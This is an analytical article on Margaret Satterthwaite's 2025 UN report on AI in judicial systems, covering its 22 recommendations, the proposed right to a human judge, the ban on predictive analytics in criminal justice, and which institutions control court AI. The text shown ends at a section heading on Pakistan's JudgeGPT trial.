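# The recommendations of Margaret Satterthwaite's 2025 UN report on AI in judicial systems

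## What the report is and whom it addresses

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, translate documents and sort incoming cases, and some judges use it to summarise evidence. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, examined how these uses affect the right to a fair trial. She made 22 recommendations to governments, courts, prosecutors, bar associations and technology companies. The UN library catalogues the report, official document A/80/169, under the heading on its cover, *Independence of judges and lawyers* (2025), and dates it 16 July 2025. Some later articles wrongly date it to 2023, possibly because the cover cites a UN resolution from that year.

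### What a Special Rapporteur can and cannot do

Satterthwaite is an American legal scholar who teaches at New York University School of Law and heads its Global Justice Clinic. She has been a UN Special Rapporteur since 1 November 2022. Special Rapporteurs are experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, which has 47 member states, to report on one human rights theme or one country. They are unpaid and get help from the UN human rights office, according to FIDH's *The special procedures of the human rights council*. Northeastern University School of Law's *Special procedures* explains that they serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their own countries. A/80/169 therefore does not represent the position of the United States or of the UN's members. The Secretary-General's note at the front only passes the report on to the General Assembly.

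*Remarks of Margaret Satterthwaite* (2024) describes the job of Special Rapporteur to the International Association of Judges, a federation of national judges' associations. A Special Rapporteur can write to a government or private body about an alleged violation and later publish the letter. She can visit countries, usually two a year, and report on them, but only if their governments invite her. She also writes two thematic reports a year, one for the Human Rights Council and one for the General Assembly, with recommendations to all member states and to others. A/80/169 is one of these reports. Satterthwaite called the influence of this work "soft power": publicity, dialogue with governments, technical advice, and a record against which people can measure later conduct.

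Satterthwaite cannot issue binding orders. When the UN Human Rights Council extended the mandate in 2014, it urged governments to cooperate with the Special Rapporteur, and the mandate has little force beyond that. In a case unrelated to AI, Satterthwaite (2026), in *UN Expert*, objected that US executive orders against named law firms appeared to punish lawyers for doing their work. She called on the government to stop, but the rulings that protected some of those lawyers came from US courts.

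The Human Rights Council extended the post for three more years in July 2026, UN Geneva (2026) reported. The decision was by consensus, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Human Rights Council concludes its 62nd session*. The extension does not commit any state to the recommendations on AI.

### How Satterthwaite gathered the material

Satterthwaite had announced the subject in that same speech to the judges, in October 2024. A public call for written input followed, and The Advocates for Human Rights, an advocacy group, listed the deadline as 2 May 2025. According to the European Criminal Bar Association, which published its own reply (ECBA, 2025), the call went to states, national human rights institutions, international organisations, civil society, scholars and activists. Amnesty International replied with *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems*. *Response to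 call for inputs* (2025), by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, described courts adopting AI in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and other countries in the region. Governments and courts also replied, including some from Austria, India, Mexico, Mozambique and Saudi Arabia.

Online meetings with judges ran alongside. The International Association of Judges' *On line meetings with the UN Special Rapporteur* (2025) lists four:

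- 24 April, Latin America: ten countries. Participants saw a presentation of Sor Juana, an AI tool that Mexico's Supreme Court was piloting to inform the public about its decisions, and each delegate then had five minutes to describe the situation at home.
- 29 April, Europe and North America: seven countries, the United States among them.
- 1 May, Asia and Oceania: Kazakhstan, Mongolia, New Zealand, the Philippines and Taiwan.
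- 2 May, Africa: judges from six countries, with representatives of the African Court and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and of several non-governmental organisations.

The judges welcomed AI for translation, transcription and faster workflows. They also worried about the lack of rules in many states and the cost of training, and broadly agreed that AI could not replace the sensitive work of judging. Satterthwaite held separate consultations with people who build legal AI tools for the public, whom she calls "Access to Justice Innovators", and with experts from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe also helped organise the consultations. The report came out less than eleven weeks after the last regional meeting.

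This method works well for collecting concerns and examples, but less well for showing how common or serious a problem is. Twenty-eight countries took part in the regional meetings, mostly through members of judges' associations, and they were not chosen by sampling. Much of the description of particular court systems comes from the states that run them. Austria described its AI-managed inbox, and Spain its case management system, Minerva (para. 34). States also reported setbacks. Satterthwaite notes, citing Austria's submission, that some chatbots had been switched off because too few people used them (para. 30). China does not appear among the countries at the regional meetings, and the passage on its courts (para. 58) relies on a 2021 law journal article by Rachel Stern and colleagues. For error rates and bias, Satterthwaite relies on published studies.

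### The binding treaty and the texts around it

The legal argument starts from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds the states that have ratified it. Under article 14, everyone is equal before the courts and has a right to a fair and public hearing by a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Anyone facing a criminal charge also has a right to a lawyer of their own choosing, free legal assistance if they cannot pay, a free interpreter if they need one, and a trial without undue delay. Article 26 guarantees equality before the law more generally. In 2024, the UN Secretary-General submitted a report that listed article 14 among the Covenant rights that AI in the justice system may affect, along with liberty, privacy and freedom of expression.

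General comment No. 32, from 2007, is a long explanation of article 14 by the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. (The Committee is separate from the Human Rights Council, whose members are states.) A general comment is not itself a treaty, but courts and governments treat it as weighty guidance on what the treaty means. Satterthwaite takes three points from it:

- The right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal is absolute, so no exception can justify taking it away (para. 10).
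- Impartiality has two parts. Judges must keep personal bias out of their decisions, and they must also look impartial to a reasonable observer.
- A fair hearing includes equality of arms, meaning that both sides have the same procedural rights, including a real chance to contest the other side's evidence (paras. 9 and 40).

Two sets of UN standards, neither of them a treaty, add detail. Under the Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary, judges are to decide cases free of improper influence "from any quarter or for any reason", which matters for AI because it covers private companies as well as governments. The Basic Principles on the Role of Lawyers restate the right to a lawyer of one's choice, and principle 4 makes governments and professional associations responsible for programmes that inform the public about their legal rights. Satterthwaite cites principle 4 to support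 the idea that access to justice includes being able to understand and use the law (para. 8).

Article 14 of the Covenant requires states that have ratified the treaty to give defendants a fair hearing, which the Human Rights Committee reads as including a chance to contest the prosecution's evidence. Satterthwaite observes that a defendant cannot meaningfully contest the output of a system whose workings its owner keeps secret (para. 40). She then recommends that rules of evidence contain no exemption for privately owned AI tools (para. 68(d)). The duty to give a fair hearing is law, but the recommended rule is one expert's view of how to honour it, and a state could meet the duty another way. The right to a human judge is likewise her view, which she introduces with the words "The Special Rapporteur considers" (para. 11).

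When she wrote, there was little binding law specifically on AI. She mentions the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, which 16 countries had signed (para. 16). Its article 5 requires parties to take measures that seek to keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice. The Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights, 63/15, without a vote on 6 October 2026, as Yuval Shany reports in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. Like other Council resolutions, it does not bind states as a treaty does.

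### What the report covers

There is no internationally agreed definition of AI, as the Secretary-General's report noted, and Satterthwaite does not offer one. She describes a "constellation" of technologies that let computers complement or take over particular human tasks, and she covers all of them (para. 2). She defines two kinds. Predictive AI uses statistics and machine learning to find patterns in data and forecast behaviour or events, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or how a judge will rule. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or software code in reply to a request, and includes tools that draft orders or summarise files. Satterthwaite adds that the risk depends on the type of technology, the task, and how people built, bought and deployed the tool. Only one of the 22 recommendations, on detention and prosecution, singles out predictive analytics, and none singles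 out generative AI.

The report covers the rights to access to justice, equality before the law, a fair trial, and a competent, independent and impartial tribunal (para. 7). Satterthwaite leaves most other rights to the UN experts and committees that deal with them. She also excludes the regulation of lawyers' own use of AI because, she says, independent bar associations have studied it extensively. The report therefore mentions only briefly the best-known courtroom failure of generative AI, lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases (para. 53). It does discuss lawyers' use of AI where it affects someone's rights, for example when rich firms can afford better tools than legal aid offices.

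### The 22 recommendations by addressee

Satterthwaite's lettered recommendations are in paragraphs 65 to 71. The table sorts them by who should act. The last column quotes her operative words, because firm instructions and suggestions look alike when summarized.

| Addressee | Para. | Recommended action | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 66(a) | Support technology that closes the justice gap, pilot it in controlled "sandboxes", share the results | should |
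| States | 66(b) | Weigh AI's added value and cost against simpler tools | should |
| States | 66(c) | Keep or improve non-digital routes to justice | should |
| States | 67(a) | Uphold the right to a human judge and a human lawyer | should |
| States | 67(b) | Digitise laws and open free public legal databases | should prioritize |
| States | 67(c) | Promote open data and regional data-sharing, within data protection law | should encourage |
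| States | 67(d) | Pay for national legal language models | should invest |
| States | 67(e) | Back a global AI fund, with a share for legal uses | should support |
| Judges | 65(a) | Decide whether courts use AI, and which tools | should |
| Judges | 71(a) | Control the adoption of technology that might affect their work | be in charge |
| Judiciaries | 71(b) | Consult widely, run pilots, seek transparency about assumptions and training data | should |
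| Judiciaries, with resources from states | 65(c) | Adopt guidelines on using AI | should |
| States and judiciaries | 69(a) | Take care when adopting AI case management tools | proceed cautiously |
| States and judiciaries | 69(b) | Take care when contracting with for-profit AI providers | proceed cautiously |
| Prosecutors | 68(a) | Do not build a case for conviction on AI evidence without rigorous testing, freedom from discrimination and a real chance of defence challenge | should avoid, unless |
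| Prosecutors and judges | 68(c) | Submit and admit only reliable AI-generated evidence in criminal trials | should |
| Bar associations, states and technology companies | 70(b) | Offer cheap or free specialist tools to small firms and public interest lawyers | consider |
| Companies | 70(a) | Follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, assess human rights impacts, remedy harm | comply |
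| Nobody named | 65(b) | Teach AI in law degrees and continuing legal education | should |
| Nobody named | 68(b) | Do not prosecute or detain people on the basis of predictive analytics | should never |
| Nobody named | 68(d) | Hold AI evidence to the standard for traditional forensic methods, with no exemption for privately owned tools | should |
| Nobody named | 71(c) | Publish key information about judicial AI systems | be made publicly available |

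Eight of the 22 recommendations are addressed to states alone. Four have no named addressee, including the most strongly worded one, paragraph 68(b). A legislature, a police force, a prosecutor's office or a court could each be responsible for acting on it. Its opening words also limit it to criminal justice systems, so it does not cover detention under immigration law.

The firmness of a recommendation's wording does not show whether it is legally binding. Satterthwaite cites no treaty provision for the word "never" in paragraph 68, and "comply" in paragraph 70(a) refers to obligations under the Guiding Principles, which are not binding. She also mentions an earlier call by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to ban AI that cannot operate in line with human rights law and to impose moratoriums on high-risk systems until safeguards exist (para. 6), but none of the 22 recommendations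 repeats the call for a moratorium.

Some of Satterthwaite's firmest statements are outside the lettered list of recommendations. She writes in paragraph 64 that AI in courts "must be governed by judges", but uses "should" in the matching recommendation. She calls replacing free legal aid with cheaper AI programmes "unacceptable" (para. 43), though no recommendation explicitly mentions this. She also discusses France's ban on using analytics to predict how individual judges will rule (para. 42), without recommending that other states copy it.

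Satterthwaite presented the report to the General Assembly on 22 October 2025. A UN press release, which Scoop carried as *States Must Avoid Techno-Solutionism, Keep Judges In Control Of AI Use* (2025), quoted her as saying that human rights depend on people, particularly judges, making decisions about the "design and deployment" of AI tools. The corresponding sentence in the report makes the slightly weaker claim that judges need "realistic and clearly defined responsibilities" in relation to those tools (para. 3), which leaves room for others to design them.

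## The right to a human judge and the limits on AI in deciding cases

Two of the 22 recommendations set limits that apply however well an AI tool performs. States should uphold "the right to a human judge and a human lawyer" (para. 67(a)), and predictive analytics should never be a basis for prosecution or detention in criminal justice (para. 68(b)). Neither recommendation bars judges from using AI. Satterthwaite lists evidence summaries, legal research and first drafts of opinions among the likely uses (para. 49), so courts have to work out when such help amounts to deciding the case.

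Satterthwaite derives the right to a human lawyer from the right to counsel of one's own choosing (para. 11), so it protects only people who have that right. A state would go against it by giving a defendant a chatbot instead of a legal aid lawyer. But many legal problems fall outside the right to counsel (para. 19). Where people have no right to free legal aid and often represent themselves, she accepts that AI tools might help them prepare and file court documents (para. 24).

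### From an independent tribunal to a human judge

The argument for a human judge has three steps:

1. Everyone has an absolute right to a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal.
2. Only a human can be independent in the required sense, give reasons, and respect the dignity of the person on trial.
3. The tribunal must therefore be human.

The absolute right comes from the Human Rights Committee's reading of the Covenant. The claim that only a human can satisfy it needs a defence, but Satterthwaite states it in one sentence in paragraph 11, without an argument or a citation. Article 14 does not say that a tribunal must be human. Her supporting reasons come in paragraph 52, as views she heard in consultations. Some said that family cases call for sensitivity and human understanding, or that only a human verdict respects a criminal defendant's dignity. Others said that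 AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision.

Judicial independence is a poor reason to insist on a human judge. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, points out that independence means freedom from interference, and that a human judge is also "programmed" by legal training, social background and prejudice. An algorithm would need technical protection from outside influence, but experts could at least inspect its data, which nobody can do with a judge's mind. A company could prevent that inspection by keeping the data secret, a risk Satterthwaite raises in paragraph 59. Górski concludes that AI judges raise no greater concern about independence than human ones. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human", 2026), wrongly cites the same essay for the view that a machine could never be independent.

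Górski relies on fairness instead. The European Court of Human Rights requires courts to examine each side's arguments and evidence properly, and he doubts AI can do so in complicated cases. In a free speech dispute, for example, a judge must know how much exaggeration the public currently tolerates in criticism. But he would let AI order payment of undisputed invoices.

Other scholars develop the arguments about dignity and reasons. In *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, Zou and Lefley (2025) interpret the European fair-trial guarantee in light of human dignity, which they take to include protection from dehumanisation. They warn that a litigant before a machine risks not being heard and not receiving human judgement or empathy. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, treats giving reasons as part of judicial power itself. According to his abstract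 in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written reasons for that case and can defend them.

These are reasons to have such a right, but existing treaties may not already contain it. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, says interpreters can draw on a treaty's words, its drafters' intentions and the legitimate expectations of the states that joined it. He also calls UN human rights officials "norm entrepreneurs", who often promote new rights. *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, says a general right to a human decision, covering loans and benefits as well as trials, would be a brand new human right. There is a stronger case that treaties already contain a right limited to courts, because article 14 is about tribunals and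 its drafters in the 1960s surely pictured human judges, though they never had to choose between human judges and machines.

Recent state practice offers slight support for a right to a human judge. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and others as having endorsed human review of important AI decisions, including judicial rulings. But they did so in ethics guidelines, and a right to human review of a machine's ruling is weaker than a right to have a human make the ruling.

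### Which arguments survive better AI

Some of the reasons for requiring a human judge depend on AI judging cases badly. Of these, the claim that "AI cannot reason" is the most vulnerable to improvements in AI. In *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, Ehrlich (2026) told trial lawyers in January that generative AI could read both sides' papers, analyse the legal issues and competently draft a ruling. Models have improved since. Górski's 2023 doubts about AI's handling of complicated evidence are also weaker now, because he tied them to AI's "current state of development".

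The argument based on AI's errors also changes with the technology. Satterthwaite cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in June 2025, in which research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated (gave false or unsupported answers) between 17 and 33 per cent of the time (para. 53). Those figures describe older versions of the products. They are still a good reason to test a legal tool before trusting its maker's claims, but they cannot support a permanent rule about who may judge.

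Bias and secrecy do not disappear as models improve. A very capable system can still learn from skewed records, and its owner can still refuse to disclose how it works.

Other arguments would hold even if AI made no mistakes. The argument from dignity concerns how a court treats a person, whatever the result. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if they could accurately predict how a good judge would rule, because the predictions would come from correlations between features such as syntax patterns in legal texts. Farooqui also argues from accountability, since judges have to explain themselves, their rulings can be appealed, and they can lose their posts for misconduct.

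Public trust is a separate ground, and the Supreme Court of Pakistan relied on it in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed* (2025). Satterthwaite quotes the court's remark that legitimacy stems from the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened" (para. 61). The dispute did not involve AI. Jamali, in *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, recounts that two brothers had been in litigation since 2018 over a tenancy in Lahore district. After ruling for the brother who claimed to be the landlord, Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah turned to the seven-year delay and recommended AI to speed up the courts, but only as an aid. Pakistani law also provides a stronger basis for requiring a human judge than article 14 does, because the constitution defines a judge as a person, and the presiding officer must write or dictate a criminal judgment.

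Trust depends on public beliefs, which can change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually ask for AI to make government decisions. Farooqui replies that people care about the process as well as the result, and may reject even a correct decision if the process seems remote or incomprehensible.

### Scholars who doubt the right

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) tests four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports it. For example, he argues that human decisions are often less accurate than machine decisions and that human minds are opaque too. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning at least that the tool does not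 rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards.

Huq disagrees with Satterthwaite less than his conclusion suggests. He would use machines only for numerous, similar decisions with plenty of past data, which excludes many civil and criminal trials. He also thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical element and would remain so for the foreseeable future. But he was writing about the prediction tools of 2020, so better AI weakens his reasons for limiting machines as well as the case for human judges.

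Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, goes further. He would evaluate an AI judge by its output alone. In his test, a panel of experts reads opinions by a machine and by average human judges without knowing which is which. If the machine's opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the humans' do, he sees no reason in principle to refuse it the job, provided it is secure against hacking. For findings of fact, he proposes a different test, using cases where the truth is known. The step from drafting to deciding resembles a promotion at a law firm, where partners check each of a junior lawyer's briefs until they trust that person's judgement. But Volokh thinks the US Constitution presumes human judges and would need amending to allow AI ones.

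In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) predicts that machines will replace judges and argues that textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of the law, should welcome this change. He imagines a country where people can ask an AI judge for an opinion before they act.

Volokh treats a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means to fair and sound results. If he is right, a machine that produces better results should decide cases instead. For Zou and Lefley, a hearing before another person has value in itself, which a blind test of written opinions cannot measure. Their argument supports a human judge more strongly than the claim that AI cannot reason, although Satterthwaite presents the two side by side.

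### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

The usual compromise is a "human in the loop", someone who reviews or approves the AI's output before it takes effect. Satterthwaite doubts that this always leaves the decision to the judge. An AI summary that omits or plays down some of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning (para. 54).

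Satterthwaite also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically (para. 56). UNESCO fears that judges would start writing reasons to justify departing from the machine's answer rather than to explain their own decisions (para. 13). Automation bias is a plausible worry, but she gives little evidence for it. Paragraph 56 cites a 2019 law review article and no experiment on judges, and in 2020 Huq found no strong evidence of automation bias with machine-learning tools. Pakistan's randomised trial of an AI tool called JudgeGPT may provide some evidence.

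Her third concern is what she calls "the myth of verification" (para. 55). A judge often cannot see whether flawed data shaped an output, and checking the output by redoing the work uses up the time the tool saved. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a judge has 100 case files, each of which takes an hour to read and summarise by hand. An AI tool summarises them in seconds, but 20 of the summaries leave out something important. Checking a summary against the whole file takes 50 minutes and catches every omission. A ten-minute check covers a fifth of the file and catches a fifth of the omissions.

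| Check on each summary | Time spent checking | Time saved | Faulty summaries left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 100 hours | 20 |
| 10 minutes | about 17 hours | about 83 hours | 16 |
| 50 minutes | about 83 hours | about 17 hours | 0 |

The time AI saves comes mostly from checks that the judge skips, though this is not true of every task. Looking up whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two, and Satterthwaite accepts that court staff can correct an automatic transcript faster than they can type one (para. 35). "Myth" is therefore too strong for verification in general, though it fits the verification of summaries and risk scores better.

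Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit rulings shows the same pressure in a government agency. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool meant to cut the ruling process from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing every recommendation. Five minutes is too short to read a hearing transcript and the evidence carefully. Agreeing with the tool is also easier, because a referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to revise the document and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

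The recommendation to uphold the right to a human judge does not specify how much the judge must do. Farooqui offers a test with six requirements: a human with final authority, transparency, a chance to challenge the result before a human, a clear legal basis with a named judge responsible, proof that the tool is reliable and does not discriminate, and less AI where more is at stake. The judge must reach the decision by independent reasoning. Yet Farooqui says that if AI one day reasons as well as people, human review will become largely symbolic but still be worth keeping. That is hard to reconcile with his objection to judges who act as a rubber stamp.

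Europe's data protection law already limits fully automated decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes from this example that the right to a human decision has failed on every count, including accuracy and dignity, and that the law needs other ways to protect human agency.

### Hard cases

Some states have begun to automate decisions on air passengers' complaints under a human judge's supervision, or are considering it, and Satterthwaite counts this among AI's promises (para. 37). Such claims depend largely on flight times and distances, though assessing an airline's excuse for a delay may require judgement. A judge who studies every decision before it goes out is still deciding, but one who only samples a few has in effect given the software the promotion that Volokh describes. Satterthwaite does not say which kind of supervision she would accept. Her phrase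 "access to a human judge" (para. 11) could fit Farooqui's proposal, which allows automated preliminary decisions in minor claims if a human will review them on request. It fits less well with the view of the judges she consulted, who agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions (para. 52).

VICTOR, a tool at Brazil's Supreme Court, speeds up the assessment of whether cases are admissible. According to a 2020 paper by Daniel Becker and Isabela Ferrari, a person takes 44 minutes on average and VICTOR takes a couple of seconds (para. 34). A wrong answer on admissibility can end a case before any judge considers it, even though the tool looks like an administrative aid. Satterthwaite notes that procedural steps can affect rights as much as final rulings do, sometimes with no real way to appeal (para. 39).

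She nevertheless writes that, with over 80 million cases awaiting judgment in Brazil, "many believe" that a tool to speed up adjudication is worth the risk (para. 47). This is in tension with an absolute right, which a backlog cannot override. Delay also violates the right to a fair trial, so a court may have good reason to accept some risk in using AI for sorting and research, but it cannot use delay to justify handing over the decision itself. The size of the backlog does not justify VICTOR either, because a tool at the Supreme Court reaches only a small share of those cases.

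Satterthwaite says that litigants in small claims "should not be required to forfeit the right to human adjudication", because a small sum may matter greatly to the person claiming it (para. 43). The word "required" seems to allow an AI decision if both parties choose it. Volokh suggests starting with arbitration, where people already agree to settle disputes outside court. Consumer and business groups could first agree on test cases and acceptable outcomes, and approve only a system that passes. But consent means little if a company puts the AI arbitrator in standard terms that customers cannot refuse. A fairer version would ask both sides to consent after the dispute has begun and keep a human judge available at no extra cost.

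The ban on predictive analytics matters most for tools like COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some US courts have used it in sentencing. A 2016 ProPublica analysis found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk (para. 60). That year, in *State v. Loomis*, a defendant argued that the tool's secret method denied him a fair process. Huq reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as it was not "the determinative factor". Paragraph 68(b) is stricter, because a score that counts as one factor among several is still "a basis" for the decision. If "detention" includes a prison sentence, the recommendation rules out the use of these scores that Wisconsin permits.

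The ban is easy to defend for prosecution, since a charge concerns a past act and a forecast is not evidence that someone committed it. It is harder to defend for detention before trial, because judges deciding on bail already try to predict whether someone will flee or reoffend, and without software they rely on their own forecasts. Huq considers bail and sentencing predictions suitable tasks for machines, though he notes the objection that there is no good measure of a person's propensity to violence. Satterthwaite gives no error rate for judges working without a score, so although her evidence shows that COMPAS was unfair, it doesn't show that a ban would reduce wrongful detention.

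The wording also leaves out scores that courts use only to release people. Satterthwaite speaks well of a Nigerian project in which AI drafts legal opinions to help prosecutors assess who could leave pretrial detention (para. 36). That tool applies the law to a case file and does not predict behaviour. If a court used a risk score to free everyone rated low risk, the score would also determine who stayed in jail.

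## Whether to adopt AI, who decides, and what training judges need

Satterthwaite wants courts and governments to justify each use of AI before adopting it, even when humans still make every decision. She warns against "techno-solutionism", which means adopting technology to solve a problem without asking whether it suits that problem (para. 63).

### The test before any purchase

Paragraphs 63 and 66 together set out a test with five steps:

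1. Name the justice problem from the point of view of the people who have it, and set goals based on data.
2. Compare AI's benefits and costs with those of simpler tools.
3. Assess the possible harms, including harm to the climate, and ask whether a less risky remedy exists.
4. Pilot the tool in a "sandbox", a controlled setting in which a government can also try out rules for it, and share the results with other states.
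5. Keep or improve the routes to justice that do not depend on digital technology.

Suppose a city finds that many tenants live with broken heating because they do not know how to complain. An AI assistant could explain the law and draft the complaint, but it would take a long time to build. Five people spent 13 months gathering and digitising the law for an assistant that covers only housing repairs in New York City (para. 27). A printed form and a telephone line might work about as well. With either approach, the court's filing system has to accept the complaint (para. 29), and the court needs enough capacity to deal with it (para. 31), or the extra complaints will only make the wait longer.

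The fifth step matters because about a third of the world's people have no internet access (para. 44), and they are often the same people whose legal needs go unmet (para. 46). Good design helps some people with unmet legal needs, but those without internet access still need an office to visit. In Nigeria, for example, Podus AI gives free legal first aid through WhatsApp in three local languages, accepts spoken questions and can connect users to a lawyer (para. 23).

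The test is sensible but loose, because Satterthwaite gives no method for measuring climate harm and no threshold for rejecting a tool. A ministry that already wants one could easily declare that the tool passes. The test also puts the burden of proof on those who want to adopt AI. In paragraph 66, Satterthwaite does not ask states to count the harm of leaving a backlog as it is, though she accepts in paragraph 47 that some benefits may justify the risks.

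Four other recommendations would create the conditions for useful AI: free legal databases, data-sharing, national legal language models and a global AI fund (para. 67(b) to (e)). Free databases are worth having even if a state never buys an AI tool, because lawyers and the public can search them. A national language model is riskier, but it would help most where the local language has little text online, since AI translates such languages less reliably (para. 33).

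### Why judges should decide

Satterthwaite recommends that judges be in charge of adopting AI and other technology that might affect their work (paragraphs 65(a) and 71(a)) and that they supervise decisions about case management software (paragraph 69(a)).

Whoever controls an AI tool can influence the judgment. A biased allocation program could send cases against the government to pro-government judges (para. 39). A private supplier can influence judges without intending to, because its product favours the most common way of solving a problem and justice sometimes requires another (para. 57). Judges from common law countries, where courts develop the law through precedent, wondered whether rulings shaped by AI would stagnate. Judges from civil law countries, where written codes are the main source of law, worried that AI would follow precedents where it should not, including foreign ones.

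Ministries often hold the budget, however. Answering a parliamentary question for the UK Ministry of Justice, Levitt said that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies on AI (*Courts*, 2025). In September 2026 another minister, Sarah Sackman, said that the government could not leave courts "stuck in the analogue age" while London's big law firms used the latest AI (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026). Neither minister claimed the power to choose judges' tools. But judges who can refuse a tool and cannot pay for a different one have only part of the control that paragraph 71(a) describes. The only resources the recommendations tell states to give judiciaries are for writing guidelines (para. 65(c)).

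England and Wales have a workable compromise, in which senior judges work with the courts service and the ministry, but the lead judge for AI chairs the steering group. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the group oversees the development, testing and deployment of tools, and must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before a new product or use goes ahead.

Judges may also lack the expertise to choose well. Satterthwaite proposes that they consult technologists, lawyers and the public, and run pilots before committing (paras. 62 and 71(b)). They need the pilots as well as the advice, as New York shows. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examined the rules, policies and guidelines on AI in the state's courts and found that they call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates. The court system's technology division approves tools as safe to use, but this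 does not mean that they suit a particular task. At least one judge has improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute.

Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that English pilots have tested how reliable AI outputs are and how much human checking they need. If courts publish the results, they would provide the kind of evidence Williams finds missing.

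Giving judges control over AI adoption does not guarantee caution, because some are enthusiastic about it. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work, making justice faster and cheaper.

It is also unclear whether "judges" in paragraph 65(a) means a chief justice, a judicial council or each judge. A council can impose a tool on a trial judge just as a ministry can. English judges may use only approved tools, but that rule alone does not force them to use any. An individual judge cannot, however, opt out of software that assigns cases or measures output. Satterthwaite wants judicial control to protect "individual and judiciary-wide independence", and she repeats the Secretary-General's warning that judges may face reprisals for departing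 from a tool's recommendation (para. 12). Yet none of her recommendations expressly gives a judge the right to disregard a tool without penalty.

China, one of Satterthwaite's own examples, is the hardest case for the rule about who selects a court's AI software. Courts there have adopted AI with the stated aim of making justice more standardised. The tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform to the model's output and may increase political oversight (para. 58). So the pressure on individual judges comes from tools their own courts adopted. A defender of the rule could fairly reply that Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so independent judges never made the choice. But then the rule works best where judges already have the independence it is supposed to protect. Where they lack it, a ban on using AI to grade their rulings would protect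 them better.

### Training and guidelines

Because judges cannot supervise tools they do not understand, Satterthwaite wants legal education to cover AI's practical uses as well as its risks (para. 65(b)). She also wants judiciaries to have guidelines on AI (para. 65(c)). In a 2023 UNESCO survey, up to 44 per cent of "judicial operators", people who work in justice systems, had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines (para. 17).

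UNESCO released its own guidelines for courts in December 2025. They cover transparency, auditing, information security and responsibility for errors, from buying a tool to evaluating it in use, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. UNESCO offers them as a reference for national and local rules. It had found that few people in the justice system had formal training in AI and that a strong majority wanted mandatory rules.

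Williams cites a more recent survey, from 2026, in which more than 60 per cent of the 112 US federal judges who replied used at least one AI tool, and 30 per cent used AI for legal research. The two surveys covered different groups, so comparing them does not show a trend, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. New York's courts already have an interim policy that requires AI training for all judges and staff. The policy treats general-purpose chatbots as unsuitable for legal research and writing, and an advisory committee adds that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment.

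The English judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. Scottish Legal News reported that, under the statement, AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Approved tools must store data in the UK and have web access switched off. The Judicial College, which trains judges, provides courses and recorded materials. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) updated earlier guidance that tells judges not to enter private information into public AI tools.

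Much of this matches Satterthwaite's recommendations, but the English judges have more confidence in human checks. They require the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. She doubts that such checks always work (para. 55).

The similarities do not show that her report caused these changes. English judges first issued AI guidance in December 2023, and New York created its advisory committee in April 2024. Satterthwaite cited UNESCO's guidelines in July 2025, five months before their release.

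Training also has limits. Williams argues that courts fall back on courses, checklists and duties of review when they lack evidence about the tools. A judge who has learned that AI makes mistakes still does not know how often a particular tool leaves a key fact out of a summary.

### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

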